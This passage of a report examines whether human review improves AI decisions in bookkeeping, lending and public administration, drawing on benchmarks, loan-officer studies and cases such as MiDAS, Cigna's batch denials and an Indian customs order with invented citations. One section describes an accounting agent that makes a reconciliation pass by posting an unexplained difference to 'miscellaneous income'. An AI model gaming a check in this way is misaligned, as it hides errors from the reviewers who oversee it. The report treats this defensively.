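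How a firm should respond to this depends on what "non-consensus" means. MIT Sloan's phrase "diverging categories" could mean that the software suggests conflicting categories for the same kind of transaction. If so, the conflict is a warning sign. A firm can have the software classify each item several times and send any with conflicting answers to a person, without showing that person the software's answers.

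The phrase could also mean that the AI's category differs from the one most accountants would choose. This is harder to deal with, because a single reviewer looking at a single proposal cannot know what other accountants would have said. If the majority's answer is the standard, some of the "errors" may be defensible but unpopular categories, as with the invoice reviewers who disagreed about why a line broke the rules.

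Even with a clear standard, groups of 50 would leave considerable uncertainty. If individual accountants' accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the estimated difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about six points. An effect confined to the few difficult items in each person's set would be even less certain.

The experiment compares accountants who have AI with accountants who don't, so it measures whether AI helps accountants. A firm with a review queue needs to know whether accountants improve the AI's classifications. To measure that, the researchers would also have to score the AI's proposals before anyone changed them. Suppose accountants alone are right on 75% of items, accountants with AI on 85%, and the AI's unreviewed proposals on 90%. AI would have raised the accountants' accuracy by 10 points, but their review would have lowered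 the AI's by 5. The experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that this combination is common when AI alone is more accurate than people alone.

Gomez-Ruiz (2025) registered a second randomised experiment, *The use of AI in accounting tasks*, which may add to this evidence. Some participants use an AI platform for an online accounting task, while a control group works without it. Accuracy is one of the main outcomes. Because the trial has the same two groups as the first experiment, it too would need a separate score for the AI's own answers to measure the effect of review.

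### How often AI picks the wrong account

The most detailed figures on plain account classification come from Digits, which has an interest in the result because it sells a bookkeeping system that competes with the models tested. *Beyond the AI Hype* (Hapke, Howard and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose language models on 17,792 real transactions from more than 100 businesses, dated November 2024 to February 2025.

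In the March 2025 edition, Hapke and colleagues report that the best general model scored about 66% and Digits' own system over 93%. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that none of 19 general models reached 70%. All the businesses were already Digits customers, which could favour a system built around such customers' books. The models are also old by now, so the 66% mainly shows how general models performed in early 2025.

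Some newer models in the Digits test were more likely than their predecessors to suggest accounts that didn't exist. Reviewers shouldn't need to spend any time on these errors, because software can easily reject any account that isn't on the company's list, as Digits' system does. The errors that get past this filter all use real accounts, which makes them harder to spot.

Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* describes a 2026 test that gave models questions based on a prepared list of accounts, with only the context needed to answer. ChatGPT 5.4 scored highest, at 77.3%. This result deserves the same caution as a vendor's test until someone independent repeats it. The questions also differ from the transactions Digits used, so comparing the results doesn't measure how much models improved between the two tests.

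### Month-end work by 2026 models

Bookkeepers also reconcile accounts, calculate accruals and explain changes, and AI agents now attempt all of these tasks. AccountingBench (Penrose, 2025), an early test, compared agents' attempts to close the books of one real software company with a human accountant's work. Because it covered only one company, it can't show how results vary between businesses.

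*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) covers 160 tasks across ten invented companies. Forty-two experts, with a median of 11 years' experience, wrote the tasks and an average of 13.7 marking criteria for each. The test isn't fully independent, because the researchers work for Mercor, which runs AI evaluations, and Ramp, which has its own accounting agent. However, running the models in a setup modelled on Ramp's own raised scores by only 1.2 percentage points on average.

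The table covers five of the nine models and gives the share of criteria each one met. "Data entry" means posting or updating transactions, journal entries, bills and invoices. It is the category closest to classification.

| | All tasks | Data entry | Schedules and accruals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 58.6% | 51.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 57.9% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 52.4% | 46.5% |
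| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 48.7% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 24.4% | 20.9% | 20.6% |

Nearly every model scored lowest on schedules and accruals. This fits Choi and Xie's study, in which experienced accountants used AI less for accruals and more for categorising transactions. They were using earlier software, but they seem to have been right about where to trust it.

These scores are not error rates for an ordinary ledger, because the experts deliberately put traps and contradictions into the files and each task required an average of 7.5 documents. A model that fails half of these criteria might still categorise nearly every petrol receipt correctly.

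The models were also inconsistent across their eight attempts at each task. Muse Spark 1.1 met all of a task's criteria at least once on 21.5% of tasks, the highest share of any model. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest share of tasks with all criteria met on every attempt, at 2.6%, or about four of the 160 tasks. A reviewer who finds an agent's work correct one month therefore has weak grounds for approving the same kind of task the next month without checking it.

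A competent reviewer will almost certainly improve the work of a model that misses more than four criteria in ten, but the review may not save any work. Tasks have an average of 13.7 criteria, and even the best model leaves about six unmet. The reviewer doesn't know which ones, and finding them may take nearly as long as doing the task from scratch.

Benchek and colleagues also sorted the failures of the three best models. Between 59% and 79% were failures of reasoning, and only about a quarter were problems with finding information or following instructions. Reviewers also had more trouble with reasoning errors in spreadsheets. A badly reasoned accrual is harder to notice than a missing document because it still comes with a number and a tidy explanation.

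Another AI marked the answers. On 1,687 criteria that three experts had also marked, it agreed with the experts' majority 97.1% of the time, so marking errors can't explain much of the models' shortfall.

### Entries that make the totals agree

AI agents can also make mistakes in response to a reconciliation check. Suppose the bank statement for March shows 1,200 dollars more than the ledger. A bookkeeper should find out what the money was. If it was a customer's refundable deposit, the bookkeeper records a liability, because the company may have to give it back. An agent instructed to make the two balances agree can instead post the 1,200 dollars to "miscellaneous income", and the reconciliation will pass even though the entry is wrong.

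This is worse than an ordinary misclassification because reconciliation can no longer find the error. Before the agent made the entry, an unexplained difference between the bank and the ledger would have made somebody investigate. Now the two agree, and a reviewer who looks at the reconciliation sees a difference of zero.

Such entries also affect later months. If the company returns the deposit in June, 1,200 dollars leaves the bank with no recorded liability to set it against. The agent may then post the payment as an expense, and the June reconciliation also passes. Profit is then too high in March and too low in June, and if the financial year ends in between, both years' accounts are wrong. Software that learns from past entries may also repeat the March error with the next deposit. The tasks in *APEX-Accounting* can't show how these errors accumulate, because they cover each company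 at only one month-end.

*FinBalance* (2026) provides some evidence on what happens when models get feedback from a ledger. It gave six models sets of accounting documents, 710 in all, and asked them for journal entries and a balance sheet. Some sets contained inconsistencies for the models to identify. The best model got 46% of balance sheets exactly right.

In a later version, a conventional ledger program calculated the differences in the balance sheet and returned them to the model. The share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in three families of models. But smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at identifying the inconsistencies in the documents.

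This shows that a model can get better at producing correct totals while getting worse at noticing that an invoice and a payment don't match. A firm that judged its software by whether the totals agree would see only the improvement. The larger gain is real, since the corrected balance sheets matched the right answer, and the results don't prove that the models invented entries to close the gap.

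Reviewers can look for these entries. Warning signs include a posting for exactly the amount of an earlier difference, an entry made shortly before the reconciliation passed, and a catch-all account such as "miscellaneous income" or "suspense". An honest correction can have the same features, so the reviewer still has to ask for the document that supports it. For the 1,200 dollars, that would be the customer's deposit agreement, which is in neither the bank statement nor the ledger.

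## Loan decisions, where later outcomes show who was right

Lending is a better test of human overrides than bookkeeping, because borrowers later repay or default. If an officer approves a loan against the AI's recommendation and the borrower repays in full, that is some evidence for the officer's judgment. Over thousands of loans, a lender can work out whether such overrides made or lost money.

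The outcome of a single loan shows little about whether the officer decided well. Approving a loan with a 10% risk of default can be a sound decision even if the borrower defaults.

### Rejected applicants

Later outcomes show who was right only when the loan was approved, because nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

| | Officer approves | Officer rejects |
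|---|---|---|
| AI advises approval | Repayment known | Repayment unknown |
| AI advises denial | Repayment known | Repayment unknown |

Suppose an officer overrides the AI 100 times, approving 50 applicants it would have denied and denying 50 it would have approved. The lender's records will show how many of the first group repay, but not how many of the second group would have repaid, because the lender never gave them loans.

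The default rate is also a poor measure of a reviewer's performance because it leaves out rejected applicants who would have repaid. Suppose 130 of 1,000 applicants would default. A lender that approves everyone has a default rate of 13%. If it rejects the riskier-looking half and 20 of the remaining 500 default, the rate falls to 4%, but the lender has also turned away 390 people who would have repaid. A lender could estimate how many such people it turns away by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, but it would have to cover the losses from defaults.

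### A lender that brought back its loan officers

The most detailed evidence on overrides comes from *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which studies a licensed lender to small business owners in Zhejiang, China. Loan officers made the lender's decisions until 2020, and an AI system made them from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then hired experienced officers from other institutions to review the AI's recommendations. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, which limited how much it could charge risky borrowers, and it wanted to reach a broader range of clients.

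The AI analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to approve the loan, along with a credit limit, an interest rate and a term. The company then randomly assigns the application to an officer. The officer spends about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the customer officer who took the application, makes the final decision and writes down the reasons. This is closer to a bookkeeper's review than the audit experiments are, because the officer starts from the AI's proposal, can replace it, and can ask for facts the AI doesn't have.

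Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers approved 61% of these loans against the AI's advice. They also changed the terms.

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit, yuan | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term, months | 16.6 | 24.6 |

The company made an average profit of 13,153 yuan per loan, and Chen and colleagues estimate that it would have made 12,109 yuan by following the AI. To compare loans of different sizes, they divide the difference in profit by the amount the borrower actually drew. On this measure, the officers added 0.21% on average. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.2%, and the officers reduced profit on about 43% of the loans.

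The 0.21% gain is small and doesn't take the officers' pay into account. It also doesn't measure accuracy, because it came mainly from larger loans. Lending more to people who repay raises profit even if the officer is no better than the AI at telling good borrowers from bad ones.

### The estimate of what the AI would have earned

The officers' profit is recorded, but the researchers have to estimate the AI's, and whether the officers' average contribution is positive or negative depends on how they calculate it. A December 2025 draft put that average at about −0.5%, with a median of 0.02% and an improvement in 52% of cases. By April 2026, the average was +0.21% and the median 0.18%.

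The likely reason is a change in how the researchers treat loans that the AI advised against. The April version assumes that the company would have lent that money to somebody else at the previous month's average rate, which was lower than the rates the AI had recommended for these applicants in case the officer approved them. This lowers the average rate on the AI's side of the comparison from 18.15% to 16.39%, which is enough to turn a small loss into a small gain.

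The assumption about loan size also matters. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000. The researchers assume the borrower would have drawn only 50,000 under the AI's limit, because that limit was half the officer's.

| | Amount drawn, yuan | Profit, yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's decision (actual) | 100,000 | 5,933 |
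| AI's terms, if the borrower draws half as much | 50,000 | 3,491 |
| AI's terms, if the borrower draws the same amount | 100,000 | 6,982 |

By the researchers' method, the officer added 2,442 yuan, or 2.4% of the loan. But the borrower could have drawn the full 100,000 under the AI's limit. In that case the officer's lower interest rate cost the company 1,049 yuan. (The last row doubles the researchers' figure for half the amount.)

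Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by showing that borrowers with higher limits draw more, almost in proportion. But officers presumably give higher limits to people who want to borrow more, so this comparison across borrowers doesn't show what one borrower would have drawn with a lower limit. When the researchers instead assume that borrowers draw a fixed amount wherever the AI's limit allows it, their findings about what makes officers more or less useful become much weaker, though several still hold.

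Miao Liu's discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man* criticises a different assumption, that the same borrowers would have defaulted under the AI's terms. Suppose an officer doubles a loan and the borrower can't keep up with the payments. The calculation counts the AI's smaller loan as a default too, so it understates the damage the officer did. Liu finds this the most troubling assumption in the paper because it implies that the AI's recommended terms carry no extra information about risk.

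The problem matters less in this sample because the company almost always recovers its principal. China has no personal bankruptcy, and the company may have collectors contact a borrower's relatives before it goes to court. But the high recovery rate also means the data contain very few of the serious losses that a human reviewer is supposed to prevent.

Privacy law bars the company from keeping rejected applications. Chen and colleagues argue that the missing applications don't distort the comparison, since officers rarely reject an applicant the AI has approved, and if both reject an applicant there is no difference to measure. Liu agrees about the average result but thinks the missing applications may distort the explanations. If officers approve doubtful applicants mainly when they have heard something good about them, the approved loans will make such information look more valuable than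 it is.

The officers' average effect is too close to zero, and too sensitive to assumptions, to tell whether they helped or harmed overall.

### Conversation, targets and fatigue

Differences in the officer's contribution between loans are more informative than the average contribution. The table shows the difference associated with each circumstance, as a percentage of the amount drawn.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in contribution |
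|---|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +0.46 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25.3% | +0.37 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Officer discussed the business's prospects | 14.1% | +0.22 |
| Approval in the busiest hours of the day | 25.6% | −0.23 |
| Approval around a public holiday | 5.0% | −0.39 |
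| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 17.6% | −0.48 |
| Customer officer worked in a remote area | 12.6% | −0.60 |
| Officer was behind the usual pace of approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.47 |

The circumstances that helped were mostly facts missing from the AI's data. One officer recorded that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation, which was now finished. An accountant who calls the project manager about an ambiguous invoice is similarly looking for information the AI doesn't have.

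Personal ties and targets harmed the officers' decisions more than tiredness did. The company assigned applications at random, so officers couldn't choose applicants from their home areas. Favourable treatment after the meeting is therefore a plausible explanation for the loss on those loans. The company deliberately put pressure on officers by showing everyone's approvals in real time on a large screen in the meeting room, and officers who had fallen behind added less value. Chen and colleagues attribute the result for remote areas to weaker supervision, since the officers are supposed to visit customer officers to make sure they don't misrepresent applications.

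The researchers attribute the lower value at busy hours and around holidays to mental fatigue. These effects are fairly small, and the researchers did not measure how tired the officers were. Officers may also receive different kinds of applications at those times.

Two of their other labels are more doubtful. They treat it as a sign of algorithm aversion when a borrower has loans from other lenders, and when an officer requests documents the AI has already processed. Officers may do worse with borrowers who have other loans only because those cases are complicated and officers handle complicated cases badly. An officer may request documents because something about the applicant seems wrong, and the effect of these requests is no longer statistically significant once the analysis includes all the other circumstances. This finding is therefore not a good reason for bookkeepers to stop opening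 invoices the software has already read.

Even the strongest of these circumstances, together with the month, the borrower's industry and the officer's identity, explains only 2.4% of the variation between loans. So a manager who knows that an officer was behind target still can't tell whether a particular override was a mistake.

Another draft of the paper separates loans the AI advised against from loans it approved, one of the checks Liu recommends. Explaining a lawsuit or odd cash flow was associated with a gain of 1.07% among loans the AI advised against and an insignificant 0.16% among those it approved. This makes sense if the conversation mainly helps an officer see that a warning sign has an innocent explanation. But the AI's profit is also hardest to estimate for the loans it advised against.

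### When the lender began to count defaults

Until July 2024, the company didn't explicitly consider loan quality when it evaluated its officers. After that, it gave equal weight to the number of loans each officer approved and the default rate on the loans they had approved over the previous twelve months.

Family support and business prospects became better predictors of the officers' contribution, and the losses from hometown ties and remote areas were no longer statistically significant. These changes are consistent with officers starting to use what they heard in meetings to judge risk rather than to justify an approval.

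But the losses associated with being behind target grew, as did those associated with complicated borrowers and repeated document requests. The effects of busy hours and holidays were significant only after the change. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers who are accountable for quality rely less on the AI and find the decisions more tiring. If so, making reviewers accountable for errors can produce more bad overrides as well as more good ones.

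The only evidence for this is a comparison of two half-years at one company. At about the same time, the company also separated its loan department from the department that recruits borrowers, which could have changed the officers' behaviour by itself.

### A few well-chosen corrections

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by setting in advance what each evaluator sees. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, had human evaluators and an algorithm assess loan applications together under four conditions. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw or didn't see the algorithm's rationale. Joint decisions were better than those of the humans or the algorithm alone, but the size of the improvement varied across the four conditions.

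The algorithm was already very accurate. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*) that the gains came from a relatively small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. Frequent disagreement made decisions worse, as we would expect with an accurate system, given the condition for review to help.

The evaluators identified recommendations worth overriding partly by noticing what the researchers call self-contradiction, when the factors behind a recommendation seem inconsistent with one another. For example, an algorithm might rate an applicant as high risk while listing a steady income and a clean payment history as main reasons. Seeing the algorithm's rationale made evaluators' overrides more selective and more effective, though not much more frequent.

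Wang and colleagues also found that differences between how humans and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but not to better results. A firm therefore can't assume that reviewers add value just because they assess loans differently from the software. Reviewers also have to recognise which disagreements to act on.

*Better together*, an article from the W. P. Carey School of Business, reports default rates from field experiments at a Chinese microlending platform. These are probably the experiments in Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025), which seem to have the same design. Loan officers received either limited or rich information. The limited version had 12 items, such as income and payment history. The rich version added about 60 more, including online shopping, phone use and visits to places such as shopping malls and hospitals.

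| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| The company before it used AI | 12.8% |
| Humans with rich information | 10.6% |
| AI alone with rich information | 5.2% |
| Humans with rich information, the AI's advice and its explanation | 3.1% |

The drop from 5.2% to 3.1% means 21 fewer defaults per 1,000 loans, a large improvement on a system that had already halved the human default rate. However, the article doesn't include approval rates, and a more cautious lender would have fewer defaults even if it were no better at choosing borrowers. Lu told ASU News that collaboration in *The Power of Disagreement* reduced wrongful rejections without a significant increase in risky approvals, which would mean the improvement there didn't come simply from more caution. To count wrongful rejections, the researchers must have observed or estimated whether rejected applicants would have repaid, but the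 interview doesn't include their method.

The W. P. Carey School of Business reports that the officers also tended to reduce the AI's gender bias when they saw its explanations. The AI treated online gaming as a key sign of creditworthiness, which favoured men because they play more. A person may be able to recognise a bad reason without extra information about the applicant.

### A slider for trade credit

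An earlier experiment tested discretion on a much larger scale. Suppliers often let business customers pay later, which is called trade credit, and they have to decide how much each customer may owe. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with Credit2B, a platform that uses a neural network to score customers and recommend credit limits. (Costello was on the platform's advisory board.)

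The sample included 428 lenders and nearly 500,000 borrowers. Half the lenders, chosen at random, got a slider set to the machine's recommended limit, which they could move up or down to reflect their expertise and private information. The others saw only the recommendation. Both groups could depart from the recommendation when they extended credit, but after the slider was introduced, the group that had it increased its departures by 18% more than the other group.

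The random assignment avoids the main weakness of the Chinese study, because the researchers could compare the actual results of two similar groups of lenders instead of estimating what the machine's recommendation would have earned. On average, customers' later payments and credit scores improved more when their lenders had the slider.

Credit risk improved only among very opaque borrowers, meaning private firms with no public financial statements and no social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms that used social media. The machine seems to have learned enough from public information about these firms that the lenders' own knowledge did not improve on its assessments. The experiment is several years old, and a current system could probably learn even more from such information.

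When lenders were competing for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but later received more orders from these customers. The machine predicted late payment and did not account for future sales, so an override that looks like a mistake when judged by late payment may have been a reasonable business decision. Costello and colleagues couldn't observe the lenders' incentives, so they can't distinguish deliberate risk-taking from poor judgment.

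### Hiding the exact score

If reviewers use an AI's score badly, showing them a less detailed score may help. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested this in *Calibrated Coarsening* with 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors. Coarsening means replacing an exact score with a few categories. It is calibrated when the cutoffs between categories are calculated rather than set by habit or a designer's taste.

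Each participant saw simplified versions of real loan applications and decided whether to approve them. They earned ten cents for every loan they approved that was repaid and every loan they denied that wasn't. The researchers assigned them at random to one of five conditions:

- no AI
- the AI's exact score
- only whether the score was above or below 30%
- only whether it was above or below 50%
- only whether it was above or below 70%

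The best threshold is approximately the point at which somebody who had only the AI's score would switch from denial to approval. Suppose approving a loan brings a gain G if the borrower repays and a loss L if they don't, and denying it brings nothing. With a probability of repayment p, approval is worthwhile if

p × G > (1 − p) × L

or, solved for p, if p is above L / (G + L). In the experiment both kinds of correct decision paid the same, so the threshold was 50%. A real lender that earns 1,000 dollars on a good loan and loses 4,000 on a bad one would need a threshold of 80%.

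People can decide better with less information. In this experiment the specialists had no useful information beyond the AI's, so the best decision was to follow the AI. If a specialist read an application, put the chance of repayment at 35%, and took a simple average of that and the AI's score, the specialist's own estimate would pull the result away from the AI's score.

| | AI's score | Average with the exact score | Average with "above 50%" |
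|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate score | 60% | 47.5%, deny | 55%, approve |
| High score | 95% | 65%, approve | 55%, approve |

The last column assumes that applicants above the threshold repay 75% of the time on average, and that the specialist knows this. Grouping the moderate score with higher ones gives the specialist a stronger reason to approve, but the coarser signal can also do harm. A specialist who estimates a 20% chance that the same high-scoring applicant will repay would approve with the exact score (57.5%) but deny with the coarse one (47.5%). The approach works if it prevents more errors near the threshold than it causes far from it. Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory requires only mild assumptions about how people misuse the score, which helps because a firm rarely knows which bias its reviewers have.

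Participants who saw only whether the score was above 50% were the most accurate, by 4 percentage points over those who saw the exact score and 6 points over those who had no AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the exact score. Participants shown the other two thresholds did worse, so the gain didn't come just from a simpler display.

The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap between participants with the exact score and an ideal decision-maker, so the full gap was about 10 points. Since the specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked, they could have reached the ideal by always following its recommendation. Even with the best display, their judgment therefore lowered accuracy by about 6 points. Coarsening made human review less harmful but still not worthwhile in this setting.

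Men and women were about equally accurate without AI, but men improved nearly four times as much with it because they were more willing to rely on it. Less experienced specialists did worse alone and improved more with the AI. Using a statistical model, Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that setting each person's threshold based on their past decisions would add another 2.5 points.

### Why the studies disagree

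| | Useful information the human had and the AI lacked | Effect of human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Small business loans (Chen and colleagues) | Some, from a half-hour meeting | Close to zero on average, with wide variation |
| Trade credit (Costello and colleagues) | Probably some, mainly about opaque customers | Better for opaque customers, worse credit risk under competition |
| Microloans (Wang and colleagues) | Not clear, but some saw the AI's reasons | Better than the AI alone |
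| Loan experiment (Dreyfuss and Hoong) | None, by design | About 6 points less accurate than following the AI |

Private information explains much of the difference. People did worst when the researchers made sure they had no extra information, and they helped most in trade credit where public data were scarce. The microloan experiment is harder to explain this way. Its evaluators seem to have succeeded because signs of the algorithm's mistakes were visible in the reasons it gave, so they could catch the mistakes without knowing more about the applicant. A better algorithm might make fewer such mistakes, and the evaluators would then add less.

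Incentives can cancel the benefit of information. An officer who knows that a borrower's renovation is finished may also be under pressure to approve more loans. Chen and colleagues cite a study of car loans by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in which software outperformed human underwriters partly because the underwriters had an incentive to underprice loans to win business. The underwriters may have understood the risks well, so such losses are not evidence of poor judgment.

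A human's involvement can also change how others respond to the result. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compared investment advice from an AI alone with advice on which a human banker had the final say, at a large European savings bank. The banker's involvement didn't reduce the quality of the advice, and customers were more likely to follow it, especially for riskier decisions. They ended up better off because the advice was good, but the same trust in bad advice would presumably have cost them money.

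### Ledger accounts without a repayment date

The lending studies give accounting firms a reason to distinguish overrides that bring in a new fact from those that don't. For example, "the client says the laptop was a gift" is a better reason to change a category than "looks wrong". The Chinese lender required its officers to record their reasons, and a firm could ask the same of bookkeepers who change a proposed category. It could then check whether overrides based on new facts are right more often. This seems likely, but nobody has shown it for accounting entries.

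Showing the software's reasons might help in a similar way. For example, the software might propose recording an invoice as a software asset based on three earlier invoices that the company recorded as staff training. A reviewer who is shown those invoices can see the contradiction without phoning anyone.

The missing-outcome problem is worse in accounting, because even the proposals that bookkeepers accept seldom produce an outcome like repayment. One exception is a refundable deposit wrongly recorded as income, where the mistake may come to light when the customer asks for the money back. But even an event that looks decisive may not show which category was right. A company that repays a loan within three months after its year end may still have been right to classify it as non-current, because the classification depends on the company's rights at the reporting date.

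The availability of outcome data also affects pay and appraisal. The lender could add default rates to its evaluations because it already had the data. A bookkeeping firm can easily count how many items each person clears, but it has no measure comparable to a default rate, so it is in roughly the same position as the lender before July 2024. Unless it re-checks a sample of entries, any target it sets will reward speed.

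A firm could easily try coarsening by having its review queue show "check" or "routine" instead of a percentage. It would set the cutoff by weighing the cost of checking against the cost of errors. In the earlier example, where a firm wanted a check on every proposal with more than a 0.57% chance of being wrong, the label would change at a confidence score of about 99.4%, provided the scores were calibrated. But the people in the loan experiment had nothing to add to the AI's score, whereas a bookkeeper may be able to open the invoice or ring the client. Choi and Xie's experienced accountants also used low scores to decide where to intervene. With a cutoff that high, items scored at 60% and 99% would both be labelled "check", and the accountants would no longer know which to open first.

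## Cases in which human sign-off failed

The mistakes in the four cases below came to light only after complaints from outside the organisations. The organisations had no later outcome to check their decisions against, as a lender does when it learns which borrowers repaid. None of the cases involves ledger accounts. The closest to that kind of classification is an Indian customs penalty that depended on whether a consignment of diamonds was natural or lab-grown, and the furthest from it is a consultancy report with false footnotes.

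### Fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. MiDAS applied fixed rules to wage and claim records. Unlike much of today's bookkeeping software, it didn't learn from past cases. A fraud finding required judging both that the agency had overpaid the claimant and that the claimant had intended to cheat.

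In most cases the computer made the finding alone, and in the others it referred the case to an investigator for further review or action. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed every case from this period in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the claimant had not appealed. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

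| | Computer alone | Computer, then investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings re-examined | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

(The 93% error rate that many articles quote comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) describes.)

The figures don't support the conclusion that investigators removed about half of the errors. The agency didn't choose at random which cases to refer, so the referred ones may have been stronger or weaker from the start. The re-examination also covered only cases that ended in a penalty, so it left out any accusation that an investigator had dismissed.

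The detection rate could therefore have been very low or very high. Suppose the computer referred 1,000 accusations, of which 850 were wrong, the same share as in the cases it decided alone. If investigators upheld all 150 correct accusations, they must have dismissed about 732 of the wrong ones to bring the error rate down to 44%, a detection rate of 86%. But if only 44% of the referred accusations were wrong, the investigators may have caught none of them. Either way, people had taken part in about 9,900 findings that the agency later withdrew.

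Some of these errors came from the wage data. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency averaged them over the weeks. For example, someone might earn $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job and claim benefits for the other seven. Averaging would show $600 a week for the whole quarter, so the person would appear to have hidden wages while claiming. About halfway through its review of the investigator cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had traced 72% of its reversals to averaged wages (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). An investigator who relied on the same averages would have seen nothing wrong with the fraud finding.

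Across the whole review, the agency's most common reason for a reversal was that the claimant had been overpaid but hadn't intended fraud. Intent is almost always an edge case, because wage records don't show why somebody filled in a form incorrectly. Records that the Detroit Free Press obtained, reported in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, suggest that a fault in importing data also caused the system to often accuse people without all the information it needed.

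In its account of the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency doesn't report how long investigators spent on each case. It credits Congressman Sander Levin and the state legislature, among others, with drawing attention to the problems. Claimants also sued in federal court. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) explains that it had stopped making computer-only fraud findings in August 2015 and that a settlement later made the change binding. By August 2017, the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

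### Batches of denials at Cigna

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, rejected claims for payment. Their account relies on internal documents and interviews with former employees, and Cigna disputes it. Although the decisions concerned medical bills, the process closely resembles a bookkeeping queue in which a reviewer can post a whole group of entries with one button.

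A program called PXDX compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. If a test or procedure wasn't on the list, the program marked the claim for denial as not medically necessary. State rules often require a company doctor to review such a denial first, and regulators told reporters they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records and the coverage policy. According to former employees, the doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing any patient records, and one former employee recalled that signing 50 took ten seconds.

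According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of roughly 70 doctors for the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told the reporters that reviewing claims individually would require hiring many more doctors.

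Like its doctors, Cigna had little financial reason to review claims properly. Former executives said processing a denial usually cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the claims were worth, and Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay some of these claims. Signing denials in batches made them cheap too. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so wrongly denying a $350 test would cost it an average of $17.50 in payments even if it lost every appeal. Unlike the firm in the earlier bookkeeping example, Cigna left most of the cost of an error to patients.

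In one case the reporters described, Cigna refused to pay for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care. It declined to give further details.

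If the former employees are right, the doctors were rubber-stamping denials, because a doctor without the patient's file could not have found the error in van Terheyden's case. But the documents don't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and we can't work that out from the review times. Many may have been correct under the patients' policies.

### A diamond penalty in India

The best-documented case from 2026 concerns customs. In October 2025, an additional commissioner of customs in Surat fined a man about 4.25 billion rupees for declaring natural diamonds as lab-grown to pay a lower tariff. The commissioner had to decide what the goods were and support the penalty with evidence and law.

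The man argued that an AI system had invented several of the judgments and articles in the signed order. The Supreme Court of India looked up each one. Justice Datta (2026) explains in *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India* that some of the cases didn't exist or had fake citations, while others were real but didn't support the point for which the commissioner had cited them. The government's lawyer didn't contest this. The false citations had also got past a second level of review at the Gujarat High Court, which upheld the penalty in January 2026.

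On 2 September the Supreme Court cancelled the penalty and ordered a different officer to decide the case again. It did not consider whether the diamonds were natural, because it had held in earlier cases that a decision relying on invented precedents is no decision at all. The ruling also doesn't establish that AI chose the category. The case is good evidence that an official signed legal reasoning without checking it, but it can't be counted as a misclassification.

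The ruling doesn't record how long the commissioner spent on the order. Officials in similar Indian tax cases have offered explanations, though all of them had reason to present themselves favourably.

- A state tax officer in Gujarat admitted drafting an order with AI and blamed his lack of experience, writes Thyagarajan, in *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders*. He was still on probation. The order was a cancellation under India's goods and services tax (GST), according to LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026), and the High Court quashed it.
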